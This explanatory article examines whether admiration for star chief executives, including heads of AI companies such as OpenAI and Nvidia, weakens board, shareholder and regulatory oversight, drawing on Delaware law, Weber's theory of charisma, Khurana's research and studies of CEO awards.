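# Does public trust in individual AI leaders weaken institutional oversight?

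## How a company leader is overseen, and how trust could weaken that

Institutional oversight of a company's leader consists of the checks available to bodies with their own authority: boards of directors, shareholders, controlling nonprofits or trusts, regulators, legislatures and courts. A leader may also have informal authority, because investors, staff, officials and the public sometimes credit a company's success to one admired person and may trust that person more than they trust the directors or the regulator. Scholars of management, finance and law have long asked whether this informal authority weakens the formal checks.

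Two boardroom reversals and the fame of a few heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have revived the question. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back four days later. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reported a similar reversal at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chair had said days earlier that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Boards at AI companies may also face decisions that other boards do not, such as whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at these companies "actually gets to say no", and pointed out that holding a legal right to intervene differs from using it. Trust in a leader could matter most when those who hold that right decide whether to use it.

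### Who can check a chief executive

The board of directors is a company leader's most direct overseer. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's powers. Directors can also reject a plan, set the leader's pay and demand information.

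Shareholders cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves, but they elect the directors and can remove them by majority vote, with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need a cause. Shareholders can also sue the directors. *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Nvidia investor did so on 4 December 2026, claiming that the directors had breached their duties by reinstating Huang. At some AI companies, another body can also appoint and remove directors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has this power over every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, has it over four of Anthropic's seven directors.

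Public bodies oversee a leader from outside the company. A regulator can demand documents, impose fines and sometimes bar a person from running a company. A legislature can change the law or make a leader answer questions under oath, as a US Senate committee did with Huang on 3 December 2026. Courts can award damages or undo a transaction, but only after someone brings a case. In January 2024, for example, the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the carmaker Tesla's pay grant to its chief executive, Elon Musk (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The court found that Tesla had told shareholders that key directors were independent when they were not. Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the grant.

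### What the law requires of directors

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and keep their private interests out of its decisions. The duty of care requires them to get the relevant information and read it critically before deciding. Courts find a breach of the duty of care only when directors are grossly negligent. A company's charter may also excuse directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but never for breaching the duty of loyalty.

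The business judgement rule protects directors further. If most of them have no conflicting interest, and they decide with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision even if it turns out badly. The rule normally covers a board whether it keeps or dismisses a gifted but troublesome leader.

Oversight therefore depends heavily on board independence, meaning directors' freedom from business, financial or personal ties to the executive they oversee. Under Delaware's statute, the test is whether a director has a "material relationship", meaning one likely to impair the director's objectivity. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, that director is strongly presumed to have no such relationship. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court looked beyond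 financial ties to friendship and long social acquaintance, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020). Admiration is harder to detect. A director who has no dealings with the chief executive and never sees that person socially would pass all these tests, even while sincerely believing that nobody else could run the company.

The Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case, requires a board to monitor the company, so in principle directors cannot protect themselves by ignoring problems. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, directors breach the duty if they either never set up a system that brings the board information, or have one and consciously ignore its reports. In both cases, a shareholder who sues must show bad faith, and a single lapse is not enough to prove it. Matera (2026), in *Algorithmic Oversight*, describes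 the whole doctrine as built around information.

Blue Bell shows what a breach might look like. Skadden (2019) recounted that test reports reaching the company's managers had identified listeria in some plants, while the board had allegedly set up no system for monitoring food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because a board must at least try to set one up. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Delaware Supreme Court clarifies the standards for director oversight liability* called this a rare step, since shareholders seldom win such claims. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang*, note that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes. The Boeing suit settled for $237.5 million. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla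 and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*.

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) argues that admired leaders are a good reason to have this duty. Directors who fear losing a star CEO may prefer not to know about the CEO's misconduct, and shareholders who profit from the CEO may accept this. Without the threat of liability, nobody inside the company has much reason to ask about misconduct.

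### Formal authority and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They argue that real authority depends on knowledge. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little will sensibly approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse.

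Suppose a chief executive wants to release a new AI model. The board, which meets six times a year, can refuse, postpone the release or dismiss the chief executive. But the directors know about the model's safety tests only from a summary by the chief executive's own staff, so they cannot tell whether the plan is careful or reckless. They have no other plan to consider, and they approve this one. The chief executive therefore has real authority over the release, even though the board keeps its formal authority.

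Aghion and Tirole express this in a short formula, which fits the imaginary board well. Let *B* be the value to the board of its own best option, *E* the chance that the board informs itself, and *e* the chance that the leader is informed. Let α be the share of *B* that the board can expect when the leader's favourite option goes ahead, so that α is high when their aims agree. The board's expected payoff is

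*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of the board's own inquiries. The first term covers the occasions when the board knows enough to choose for itself. The second covers those when it approves the leader's proposal. The board does best where (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), that is, where the gain from a little more checking equals its cost. That gain shrinks as α or *e* rises. A board will therefore check less the more it believes that the leader shares its aims and knows the business.

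An invented example shows how much a board's belief about α can matter. Suppose *B* = 1, *g*(*E*) = *E*²/2, and the leader is informed 90% of the time. A board that puts α at 0.5 informs itself 55% of the time, and the leader's proposal settles about 41% of decisions. A board that puts α at 0.9 informs itself only 19% of the time, and the leader's proposal settles about 73%. This saves the board work if the leader deserves the confidence. But if the true α is 0.5, the board's expected payoff drops from about 0.60 to 0.54, even though no director has been disloyal or lazy.

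Subordinates also gain real authority when their superiors have too much to handle or when decisions cannot wait. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who start paying attention only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. A subordinate whose aims differ widely from the superior's also has reason to withhold information, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule them. But subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect less interference, so closer oversight has a drawback even when it works.

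The basic model does not depend on a subordinate threatening to quit, but when the subordinate is a famous chief executive, that threat may matter more than any shortage of information.

### Whose trust, and what it can do to a board

Staff can put the most immediate pressure on a board, because they can leave together. If the board dismisses a leader whom staff want to keep, the company may lose the people who make it valuable. OpenAI's employees revolted within days of the board dismissing Altman.

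When a board displeases investors, they can withhold money, sell their shares or vote directors out, but they can also choose not to. Hamdani and Kastiel give the example of Netflix, where 73% of shareholders backed a non-binding proposal in 2013 to split the posts of chief executive and chair. By 2020, 25 governance proposals had won majorities, and the company had consistently disregarded them. Shareholders still re-elected the chief executive, Reed Hastings, by clear margins. They did punish other directors, six of whom fell short of a majority in at least one election, but the company's voting rules let those directors stay.

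Officials who trust a leader can decline to open an investigation or settle one on lenient terms. A board may still back a leader whom officials distrust. Sonnenfeld and Tian reported senior Republicans' calls for Huang's resignation less than two weeks before Nvidia's directors reinstated him.

The public has no vote on a company's board, so its trust in a leader affects oversight indirectly, through customers who stay or leave and politicians who notice whom voters admire. A poll showing that a leader is popular is therefore weak evidence about oversight unless someone can show which director, official or investor that popularity influenced.

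### Routes from trust to weaker oversight, and back

The simplest way trust could weaken oversight is by leading directors to defer to the chief executive. They may approve a merger, or drop a promising board candidate whom the chief executive dislikes, because they sincerely believe the chief executive has better judgment than they do. Hamdani and Kastiel stress that this can happen even to directors who have no ties to the leader and want to serve shareholders, so appointing more independent directors might not help.

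Fear of the leader's exit works differently, because a director can feel it without admiring the leader. It also makes boards tolerate misconduct only up to a limit. Hamdani and Kastiel reason that if investors credit a chief executive with 5% of the company's value, the board will tolerate misconduct that costs less than 5%, but not more. This limit protects shareholders better than anyone else, because harm to outsiders counts only if it lowers the company's value.

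Directors who are critical of a chief executive may also keep quiet, because a well-connected executive can affect their later careers and a reputation for making trouble could lose them other appointments. This silence is hard to study because it leaves little evidence in minutes and votes.

Finally, regulators may rely on the leader's word because, like the imaginary board, they get much of their information from the company. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. Regulators may plausibly question a trusted leader's account less, but the best-known example supports a slightly different claim, that a regulator may hold back because it fears the effects of a leader's exit. In 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private, and the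 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, said the statement had no factual basis. Under the settlement, Musk paid $20 million and stepped down as chair but remained chief executive. Experts suggested that the SEC held back because removing him would have hurt Tesla's shareholders.

Fame can also bring a leader under closer inspection. Delaware courts usually dismiss suits over executive pay and other business decisions. In 2018, though, the Court of Chancery allowed a suit over Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity. It treated Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder, partly because the company depended so heavily on his vision. His reputation thus helped expose him to a stricter test, which he passed at trial in 2022. Delaware's current statute makes it harder to treat a leader this way. Someone without a majority of the votes or the right to fill most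 board seats must now hold at least a third of the votes to count as a controlling shareholder, however much the company depends on that person.

A leader can also lose their reputation, and with it the protection it gave them. Netflix accepted the governance changes its investors wanted only in early 2022, after its share price had fallen sharply. John Schnatter, founder and public face of the pizza chain Papa John's, owned almost 30% of its shares. He lost the chief executive's post after he publicly criticised the National Football League in November 2017, and he resigned as chair the following July after press reports that he had made offensive remarks on a conference call. The shares closed 11% higher that day. To keep him from gaining control, the board then adopted a "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for a shareholder to go above a set stake.

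### Rival explanations

A leader may survive a challenge because of voting control rather than trust. Dual-class shares give some holders, usually founders, more votes per share than others, and a board can do little against a person who can replace it. Reputation can also protect a leader without voting control, as it did Hastings, who held a tiny fraction of Netflix's votes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025) likewise describes star executives as drawing authority more from charisma than from the size of their stakes. Still, trust and voting control are hard to separate. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that founders get extra votes when a company first sells shares to the public because investors then think them indispensable. On their view, voting control often originates in investors' trust and can remain after that trust is gone.

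People may also support a leader for financial reasons. Key-person risk is the loss a company would suffer if one individual left, and everyone who holds shares, including staff, would share that loss. They may therefore campaign for a leader they neither like nor believe. The best check is to look at supporters who had nothing to lose financially, and at whether support faded when the leader's honesty came into doubt or only when the share price fell. Trust and financial interest sometimes can't be separated, because an investor's trust in a star executive is largely an expectation of profit.

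The board may also have caused its own defeat. Directors can act without a successor ready, give reasons that nobody understands, or forget to warn the investors whose money they need. They can also lose their nerve. A governance expert said that the decision to rehire Huang showed a "lack of courage", according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026). Blaming the directors assumes that a firmer board could have held out. Testing that assumption requires a case where a well-prepared board faced an equally admired leader.

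## Charismatic authority and the search for star executives, 1922 to 2002

### Weber's three kinds of authority

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of authority that rests on trust in one person. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) asked why people obey commands. Habit, affection and self-interest play a part, but Weber thought they could not reliably hold an organisation together unless people also believed that those giving orders had a right to do so. He called this belief legitimacy and distinguished three grounds for it.

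Under traditional authority, people obey a chief, such as a hereditary king, because long-standing custom gives the position its power. Under legal-rational authority, they obey a set of rules, and obey a person only as the holder of an office and within its limits. A modern company works this way on paper, since the chief executive's powers come from the board and pass to the next holder of the job. Weber added that officials do not own what they administer and must account for its use. Under charismatic authority, people obey an individual because they believe that person has exceptional gifts.

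Weber took the word charisma, "the gift of grace", from early Christianity but used it neutrally. By his definition, a leader has charisma if followers think so, and he declined to judge whether they are right.

Charismatic authority belongs to the person, so no rule marks where it ends. Weber described the circle around a purely charismatic leader as having no appointments, dismissals, careers or fixed areas of responsibility. The leader calls people to serve and steps in wherever they seem to fall short. Followers regard recognising the leader as a duty, so they think anyone who resists is doing wrong. A board's right to dismiss a chief executive rests on the idea that the board granted the executive's authority. Staff and investors who think the authority is personal may treat a dismissal as illegitimate even if the directors followed every rule.

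Weber did describe one check on such leaders, which is that they must keep proving themselves. They will probably lose their authority if they fail for long, above all if they stop benefiting their followers. Chinese emperors had to do public penance after droughts and floods, and might have to abdicate. This is a crude form of oversight, because leaders can lose authority through bad luck as well as bad conduct, and it does nothing about misconduct that benefits their followers.

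Weber's pure type of charismatic authority fits a company only loosely. He thought charismatic leaders and their disciples despised regular income, which is a poor description of executives with stock options. He also warned that people sometimes feign loyalty out of opportunism or self-interest.

### From a person to an office

Weber thought that purely charismatic authority exists only while a movement is starting. Followers want the movement to last, and the leader's staff want this even more, because they need incomes, family lives and secure positions. They therefore turn the leader's personal authority into customs or rules, a process Weber called routinisation.

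Weber listed six ways of finding a successor when a charismatic leader goes. Followers can search for someone with prescribed marks, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The old leader can name an heir, the staff can choose one, or the position can pass to a relative. A ritual such as anointing can also transfer charisma to a new person. This last method can produce what Weber called the charisma of office, which leads believers to respect a consecrated priest whatever the priest's personal qualities.

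A company routinises a founder's authority through employment contracts, board committees and succession plans. These help oversight by separating the powers of the job from the person who holds it. But routinisation can also protect a leader, as when investors' early trust in a founder becomes a lasting legal right to extra votes. Giving power to a group also doesn't guarantee that its members will share it equally. Talcott Parsons, who introduced Weber's book to English readers, observed that one member of a board or committee tends to become at least first among equals, citing the growing power of British prime ministers.

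### The romance of leadership

Weber left open whether followers judge their leaders well. In *The Romance of Leadership*, Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich (1985) argued that people routinely give leaders too much credit and too much blame, because a leader is a simple explanation for results that have many causes.

Their archival evidence included Wall Street Journal articles about 34 large companies from 1972 to 1982, which emphasized leadership more when business was going well. General business magazines showed a similar pattern, but doctoral students wrote more dissertations about leadership after the economy had done badly. These correlations alone are not conclusive, since good leaders might have produced the good years that reporters then wrote about.

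The experiments dealt with that problem by having observers explain outcomes the researchers had chosen. Bligh and Schyns report in *The Romance Lives On* that, in all three experiments, observers were more likely to attribute extremely good or bad results to the leader than to subordinates or outside events, even though all were equally likely causes.

This bias could mislead directors who negotiate a chief executive's contract just after a record year. Extreme results usually owe more to luck than ordinary ones do, so a record year tends to be followed by a less impressive one. The directors may therefore pay for ability when the results were partly luck.

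Unlike directors, however, the experimental observers had no stake in the organisation, no legal duties and little information. Excessive belief in leaders can also hurt the leaders themselves. Bligh and Schyns describe a 2003 study by Gibson and Schroeder in which people blamed senior managers more than junior employees for failures but did not give them more credit for successes. A board with the same bias might dismiss a chief executive for an industry-wide slump.

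Scholars have also suggested that people romanticise distant leaders more than close ones, because colleagues see the constraints on what a leader can do. If so, investors and the public should be more prone to this error than staff, with part-time directors perhaps somewhere between. Bligh and Schyns knew of no study that had tested this. Meindl claimed only that "it is easier to believe in leadership than to prove it", not that leaders were unimportant. "No More Heroes" (2018), a later review by Collinson, Jones and Grint, criticises leadership researchers for continuing to describe leaders, and sometimes whole teams, in heroic terms.

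### Khurana's corporate saviours

In *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002), Rakesh Khurana of Harvard Business School applied Weber's ideas to the hiring of chief executives. He followed about 850 of the largest American public companies over 17 years and interviewed chief executives, directors and search consultants. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO*, 90 to 140 of these companies needed a new chief executive in a typical year, mostly because the previous one had retired. Outsiders took a third of the jobs.

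Khurana traced the demand for stars to a change in who owned companies. Institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds held less than 10% of American shares in 1950 and about 60% by 2002. Their holdings had become too large to sell quickly without pushing down the price, so they pressed boards to act instead. They published lists of the worst boards and criticised particular companies in full-page newspaper advertisements. Boards that had once approved whichever successor the outgoing chief executive picked began to dismiss chief executives.

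This pressure strengthened oversight, but it also changed what boards looked for in a chief executive. Investors and the business press blamed poor results on the chief executive, so they expected a new one to put things right. Their model was Lee Iacocca, whom admirers credited with saving the carmaker Chrysler single-handedly. Khurana pointed out that these admirers tended to forget the government's loan guarantee and the concessions from Chrysler's workers. A board anxious to satisfy investors now had good reason to hire someone investors already admired.

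Directors were badly placed to judge candidates beyond their reputations. In Business Standard's *Shattering The Myth Of The Super CEO*, Khurana said that boards met about four times a year, for two or three hours. Their job specifications listed qualities such as decisiveness and high energy, and were too vague to show which industry the company was in. Some directors told him they could recognise a leader within two minutes. About 75% of candidates had already been a chief executive or president, and 70% came from companies that were performing well.

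Khurana argued that directors wanted a choice they could defend. They could not know who would do well, but nobody would criticise them for picking the head of a successful company. They were making the error Meindl and colleagues had described, treating a company's results as a measure of its leader's ability. In Weber's terms, they were using bureaucratic procedures to search for a charismatic leader.

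A board that searches like this weakens its own bargaining position. Because there are few top jobs and few people whom directors consider capable of doing them, a favoured candidate can ask for a lot. Khurana argued that directors afraid of losing the candidate would concede extravagant pay and extra powers, including the chair's post. Directors may also scrutinise the person they hire less closely, because once they have told investors that they have found a saviour, they cannot easily question that person without questioning their own judgement.

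AT&T, the American telephone company, shows how this could happen. In 1997 its directors passed over John Zeglis, an insider who knew the newly deregulated business well, and hired Michael Armstrong from Hughes Electronics. AT&T's market value rose by $4 billion the day they hired him, which also gave the directors an idea of what losing him might cost. His pay package later included a guaranteed price, worth $10 million, on some of his shares. He spent heavily on cable television, mobile phones and internet services, and by Khurana's figures AT&T's debt grew from $6.7 billion to $67 billion in four years. By December 2000, AT&T had cut its dividend for the first time and its shares had fallen from $60 to $18 within a year. The board met that month without Armstrong to review his performance, and gave him a standing ovation when he returned to the room.

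The case does not prove that an insider would have done better. AT&T's previous chief executive, Robert Allen, was an insider, and his takeover of the computer maker NCR went badly. Profits from long-distance calls were also shrinking, whoever was in charge.

Khurana went too far when he used such industry trends to argue that leaders matter little and told Business Standard that no large study had ever found a chief executive effect. In a Harvard Business Review article, quoted in MediaPost's *Celebrity CEOs Downgraded by HBR*, he attributed 30% to 45% of performance to industry and 10% to 20% to yearly economic changes. This leaves 35% to 60% for everything else, including the chief executive. AT&T's borrowing also suggests that a leader can matter a great deal, at least for the worse. Sadun (2022), in *The Myth of the Brilliant, Charismatic Leader*, argues more defensibly that believing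 in superhero leaders is dangerous, but not mainly because chief executives are unimportant.

### Enron and Tyco

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Fortune magazine had named it America's most innovative company six years in a row, and the business press admired its leaders, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling. Enron's code of conduct restricted executives from profiting from businesses that dealt with the company. In their most notorious decision, the directors waived this rule so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that traded with Enron, some of which helped it disguise its finances.

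*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by a US Senate subcommittee, found that the board had approved such arrangements three times in 1999 and 2000. In February 1999 the auditor, Arthur Andersen, had told the board's audit committee that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk. Management had promised the directors that senior officers would review each deal with the partnerships. The directors later said that management and Andersen had misled them, but they did not find out how much Fastow was making from the partnerships until October 2001, when he put it at $45 million.

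Fame explains only part of this. Few people outside finance had heard of Fastow, although the directors may have trusted the arrangement because Lay and Skilling supported it. Money explains it more directly. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half for non-audit work, so it had much to lose by upsetting management. Lay made about $123 million from stock options that year, which gave him a strong interest in a high share price. Each director received roughly $350,000 a year in cash and shares, and some also had consulting contracts with Enron. These incentives could have worked the same way under an obscure chief executive. Enron is also a poor test of Khurana's account of hiring, because Lay had led the company since the 1980s and Skilling had risen within it.

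In 2005 a jury convicted Dennis Kozlowski, former chief executive of the conglomerate Tyco, and Mark Swartz, its former finance chief, of stealing from the company, partly through unauthorised bonuses and forgiven loans. Both men said that directors had approved the payments, so the central question was whether the board knew what was happening. If the jury was right, the board had failed to discover that Kozlowski was breaking its rules, rather than waiving them for a star. The full board also learned only in January 2002 that one of its members, Frank Walsh, had received $20 million for helping to arrange a takeover.

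In The Hill's *A famous CEO is often bad for business*, the management professor Jonathan Bundy calls Tyco's board a rubber stamp and argues that people tend to defer to famous chief executives. Deference might explain why the directors asked so little of Tyco's chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, but Bundy gives no evidence that they admired him too much to question him, and concealment by Kozlowski could explain it equally well. Congress focused on money and accounting in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audited and banned most company loans to executives.

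Khurana's theory fits AT&T better than it fits the scandals at Enron and Tyco. AT&T's directors knew that the shares had collapsed and applauded anyway, whereas executives at Enron and Tyco hid important facts from their boards.

### Charisma before and after success

A more basic objection to the theory is that people may call leaders charismatic only because their companies have done well. Weber's definition allows for this, since a leader has charisma only as long as followers recognise it, and they tend to stop when success runs out. If charisma is just another word for success, boards that defer to charismatic leaders are simply deferring to successful ones, which may be sensible. Bligh and Schyns cite two experiments that strengthen the objection, in which information about performance shaped people's views of a leader more than their general tendency to believe in leaders did.

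The ovation at AT&T is some evidence against this, because the directors still admired Armstrong after the shares collapsed. But they had backed his strategy and may have been defending their own decisions. They may also have expected the strategy to work eventually.

A better test would measure charisma before anyone knew the results. Researchers could ask people to rate recordings of newly appointed chief executives without telling them who the speakers were or how their companies later performed. They could then compare leaders with similar results and voting power, and see whether boards were more likely to make the higher-rated ones chair as well, paid them more, or kept them longer after losses. If so, success alone could not explain the difference. Researchers could also compare executives who won a prominent award with similar ones who narrowly missed it, as later studies of famous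 chief executives have tried to do.

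## What studies of famous chief executives found

A celebrity executive is so widely known and admired that outsiders credit them with the company's results. Researchers cannot assign celebrity at random, but they can study awards such as "CEO of the Year", which magazines give on known dates. An award immediately raises an executive's standing without changing the company or its board, so comparing winners with near-winners can show the effects of that higher standing.

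### Matching winners with near-winners

Malmendier and Tate made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Superstar CEOs* (2008), which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2009. They compiled by hand a list of chief executives who won national awards from ten magazines and other organisations between 1975 and 2002. Their main results use the 264 wins from 1992 onwards, when detailed pay data begin.

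The winners' companies had average assets of $54 billion, against $10 billion for the other companies in the data, and earned twice the return on those assets. Executives with such strong records are likely to do worse afterwards even without a prize. Because of this tendency, called mean reversion, a simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether winning a prize harmed performance.

Malmendier and Tate dealt with this problem by comparing each winner with a non-winner who had been about as likely to win. They first estimated every executive's probability of winning in each month when an award was announced, based on the company's size, share valuation, recent returns and industry, and on the executive's age, sex and time in the job. They then paired each winner with the non-winner whose probability was closest. A winner with a 22% chance, for example, might be matched with someone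 with a 21% chance who ran a similarly large and successful company. After a lucky run, both companies' performance would be expected to fall back by the same amount, so any further gap between them might come from the award.

The winners and matched non-winners were similar. The non-winners ran companies with average assets of $51 billion and a return on assets of 9%, compared with 10% for the winners. They also resembled the winners on 15 characteristics not used in the matching. Winners had earned higher returns between one and three years before the award and had been in the job about a year longer, but Malmendier and Tate traced both differences to a few extreme cases.

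### After the award

Over the next three years, the winners' shares fell 61 percentage points short of what their earlier behaviour predicted. The matched non-winners' shares fell 35 points short, so more than half of the winners' shortfall was mean reversion. The remaining gap was 26 points, or 15 when Malmendier and Tate matched executives on each characteristic directly. They also calculated that a portfolio that held winners' shares and bet against those of their matches would have lost about half a percent a month, or 18% over three years.

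Investors apparently did not expect this, since share prices hardly moved when the awards were announced. The evidence on profits is weaker. Winners' return on assets fell by 4.0 percentage points over three years, compared with 1.7 points for their matches, but chance could explain the difference.

Pay is better evidence of oversight, because directors set it. In the year of the award, winners' total pay rose by an average of $7.8 million, while their matches' pay fell by $0.8 million. The difference came from shares and options, as cash pay rose about equally in both groups. Because results got worse and directors did not cut cash pay in exchange, Malmendier and Tate doubted that boards had granted the shares to tie newly powerful executives more closely to their companies' results.

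They also found that the next-highest-paid executive at the company did not share the increase, which points to the winner's personal bargaining power. However, Graffin, Wade and colleagues (2008) found in *The Impact of CEO Status Diffusion on the Economic Outcomes of Other Senior Managers* that senior colleagues of high-status chief executives did earn more. A board that rewards a whole team may simply think the team is good.

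Winners also spent more time on other things. An executive with three or more awards was over three times as likely to publish a book in a given year as the average chief executive. Among winners, 6.8% sat on five or more outside boards, compared with 3.2% of other executives. Winners also had slightly better golf handicaps. These comparisons are rougher than those for returns and pay because too few chief executives write books or hold five directorships for Malmendier and Tate to use their matching method. The results for books and boards also generally lost statistical significance under a stricter calculation of the margin of error.

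Earnings management means adjusting reported profits to hit a target. One sign of it is a company meeting analysts' forecasts to the exact cent suspiciously often. Companies met forecasts to the cent about four percentage points more often after their chief executive had won an award, and about ten points more often after a fourth award. Malmendier and Tate followed the same executives over time, so they could rule out that winners had always reported this way.

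### Weak governance and the cost of fame

The result most relevant to oversight comes from Malmendier and Tate's comparison of companies with stronger and weaker governance. They used an index that counts the provisions protecting managers from a takeover, such as staggered boards and poison pills. More provisions mean weaker shareholder rights. Executives at weakly governed companies were no more likely to win awards, but outcomes after an award were very different in the two groups. The table gives the gap between winners and matched non-winners in each group. Only the figures in the bottom row are statistically significant.

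| Provisions protecting managers | Share return over three years | Total pay in the award year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer (strong governance) | +6.6 points | −$0.8 million |
| 8 or 9 | −4.1 points | +$5.5 million |
| 10 or more (weak governance) | −22.9 points | +$9.4 million |

Outside directorships and golf handicaps followed the same pattern. Winners' handicaps were 1.8 strokes better than other executives' at the weakly governed companies and almost the same at the best-governed ones. Malmendier and Tate concluded in a summary for a Harvard Law School website that the damage appears avoidable and that boards should monitor a chief executive more closely after an award.

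The evidence of harm at weakly governed companies is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that good governance prevents it. Only 68 winners worked at the best-governed companies, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect on their share returns anywhere between a loss of 40 points and a gain of 53. The gap between the best- and worst-governed groups is barely statistically significant over one year and could be due to chance over three. When Malmendier and Tate used other statistical methods, the small gain at well-governed companies usually became a loss.

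If the pattern is real, it suggests that fame does most harm where formal checks are already weak, but it is weaker evidence on whether fame can erode strong ones. The index also counts legal defences against outsiders, so a company could score well even if its directors never ask the chief executive hard questions.

How winners are chosen may also bias the estimate, because judges may know things that the data leave out. *Judging a noisy signal* (2024) argues that award judges interpret good results in context rather than simply rewarding them. If judges can spot unusually able executives, winners would have outperformed their matches without the award, so the award does more harm than estimated. If judges tend to pick executives whose good luck is about to end, the award does less harm than estimated.

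The non-winners may also have changed their behavior. Rice Business' *Failing to win awards can drive CEOs' risky decisions* describes research in which acquisitions by passed-over chief executives rose 8.2% more than those in control groups. *Star CEOs* (2024) likewise found that chief executives took more risk after a direct rival won an award. Some of the non-winners Malmendier and Tate used as matches were probably such rivals. If envy led them to make bad deals, the comparison made the winners look better than they should have.

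### What investors think an award is worth

An event study estimates an event's effect on a company's value from the share-price change that market movements do not explain. The researcher finds the day the news came out and uses the preceding months to work out how the shares normally move with the market. Suppose they usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. On the day after the chief executive wins a medal, the market rises 0.5%, so the shares should rise 0.6%. If they rise 0.85%, the abnormal return is the difference, 0.25%. For a company worth $20 billion, that means investors valued the news at about $50 million.

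*The Burden of Celebrity* (Wade, Porac and colleagues, 2006) examined how share prices reacted to 186 medals that the magazine Financial World gave to chief executives of large American companies between 1992 and 1996. The average abnormal return was 0.25% on the day after the announcement and 0.47% over the announcement day and the two days after it. Researchers average over many events because a quarter of a percent at one company proves nothing, since shares move by more than that every day for no obvious reason. Malmendier and Tate found no such reaction, possibly because they used the magazines' cover dates, whereas Wade and colleagues searched for the first public mention of each medal.

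Event studies become less reliable over longer periods. From the third day to the 240th, the medal winners' shares fell 8.2% short of the return predicted from their past performance. But when Wade and colleagues instead subtracted the market's return from the shares' return, they found a small, insignificant gain.

The two methods' different benchmarks can explain the conflict. Suppose a share beat the market by 0.03% a day before the medal and exactly matched it afterwards. Over 240 days, the first method would show a loss of about 7%, because it projects the earlier good run forward, and the second would show no loss. The companies had done worse than before, but no worse than the market. Wade and colleagues then tried to allow for mean reversion by accounting for each company's earlier returns. They still found that a medal went with a return about 11 points lower in the same year, but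 found no effect on profitability.

Their results on pay only partly support the idea that boards indulge famous chief executives. A medal raised a chief executive's pay by about 10% that year. This is far less than Malmendier and Tate's figure, perhaps because most of these medals were bronze and the method gave less weight to a few very large option grants. Medals from the previous five years also raised pay, but only while the company was making a profit for its shareholders. When shareholders lost money, past winners earned less than executives without medals whose companies had done equally badly.

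Directors who credit a star chief executive with success apparently also blame that person for failure, as Meindl's work on the romance of leadership would predict. Wade and colleagues suggested that these expectations could themselves act as a check. The expectations were not demanding, though, because about nine-tenths of their sample met them.

### Praise and overpriced acquisitions

A company that buys another usually pays a premium over the target's market price, and an overconfident chief executive may overpay. Wade and colleagues built partly on a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions by Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick. They could not measure hubris directly, so they used three signs of it: the buyer's recent performance, recent press praise for its chief executive, and a measure of the executive's self-importance. All three were associated with higher premiums. The buyers' shareholders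 lost money on average, and they lost more when the premium and the signs of hubris were greater.

Hayward and Hambrick also found that the link between hubris and premiums was stronger where company insiders held a large share of the board seats and where the chief executive also chaired the board. More vigilant boards seem to have restrained confident executives. This is more direct evidence about oversight than a fall in share returns, because it compares different boards facing the same kind of temptation. But some of the weak boards in the sample may have been weak because their chief executives were already stars. Khurana argued that a sought-after candidate can demand the chair's post as a condition of taking the job.

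Later studies cast doubt on whether fame makes executives overpay for acquisitions. Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums*, found that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller premiums, with exceptions depending on company performance. People who have just become famous have a reputation to lose, which can make them careful. *High profile leadership celebrity CEOs and corporate cash reserves* reports that celebrated executives keep more cash in the company, and gives the same explanation. Hayward and Hambrick counted good performance and self-importance as well as praise, so their findings do not flatly contradict the later ones. Together, the studies suggest that praise is more dangerous when the recipient is already overconfident.

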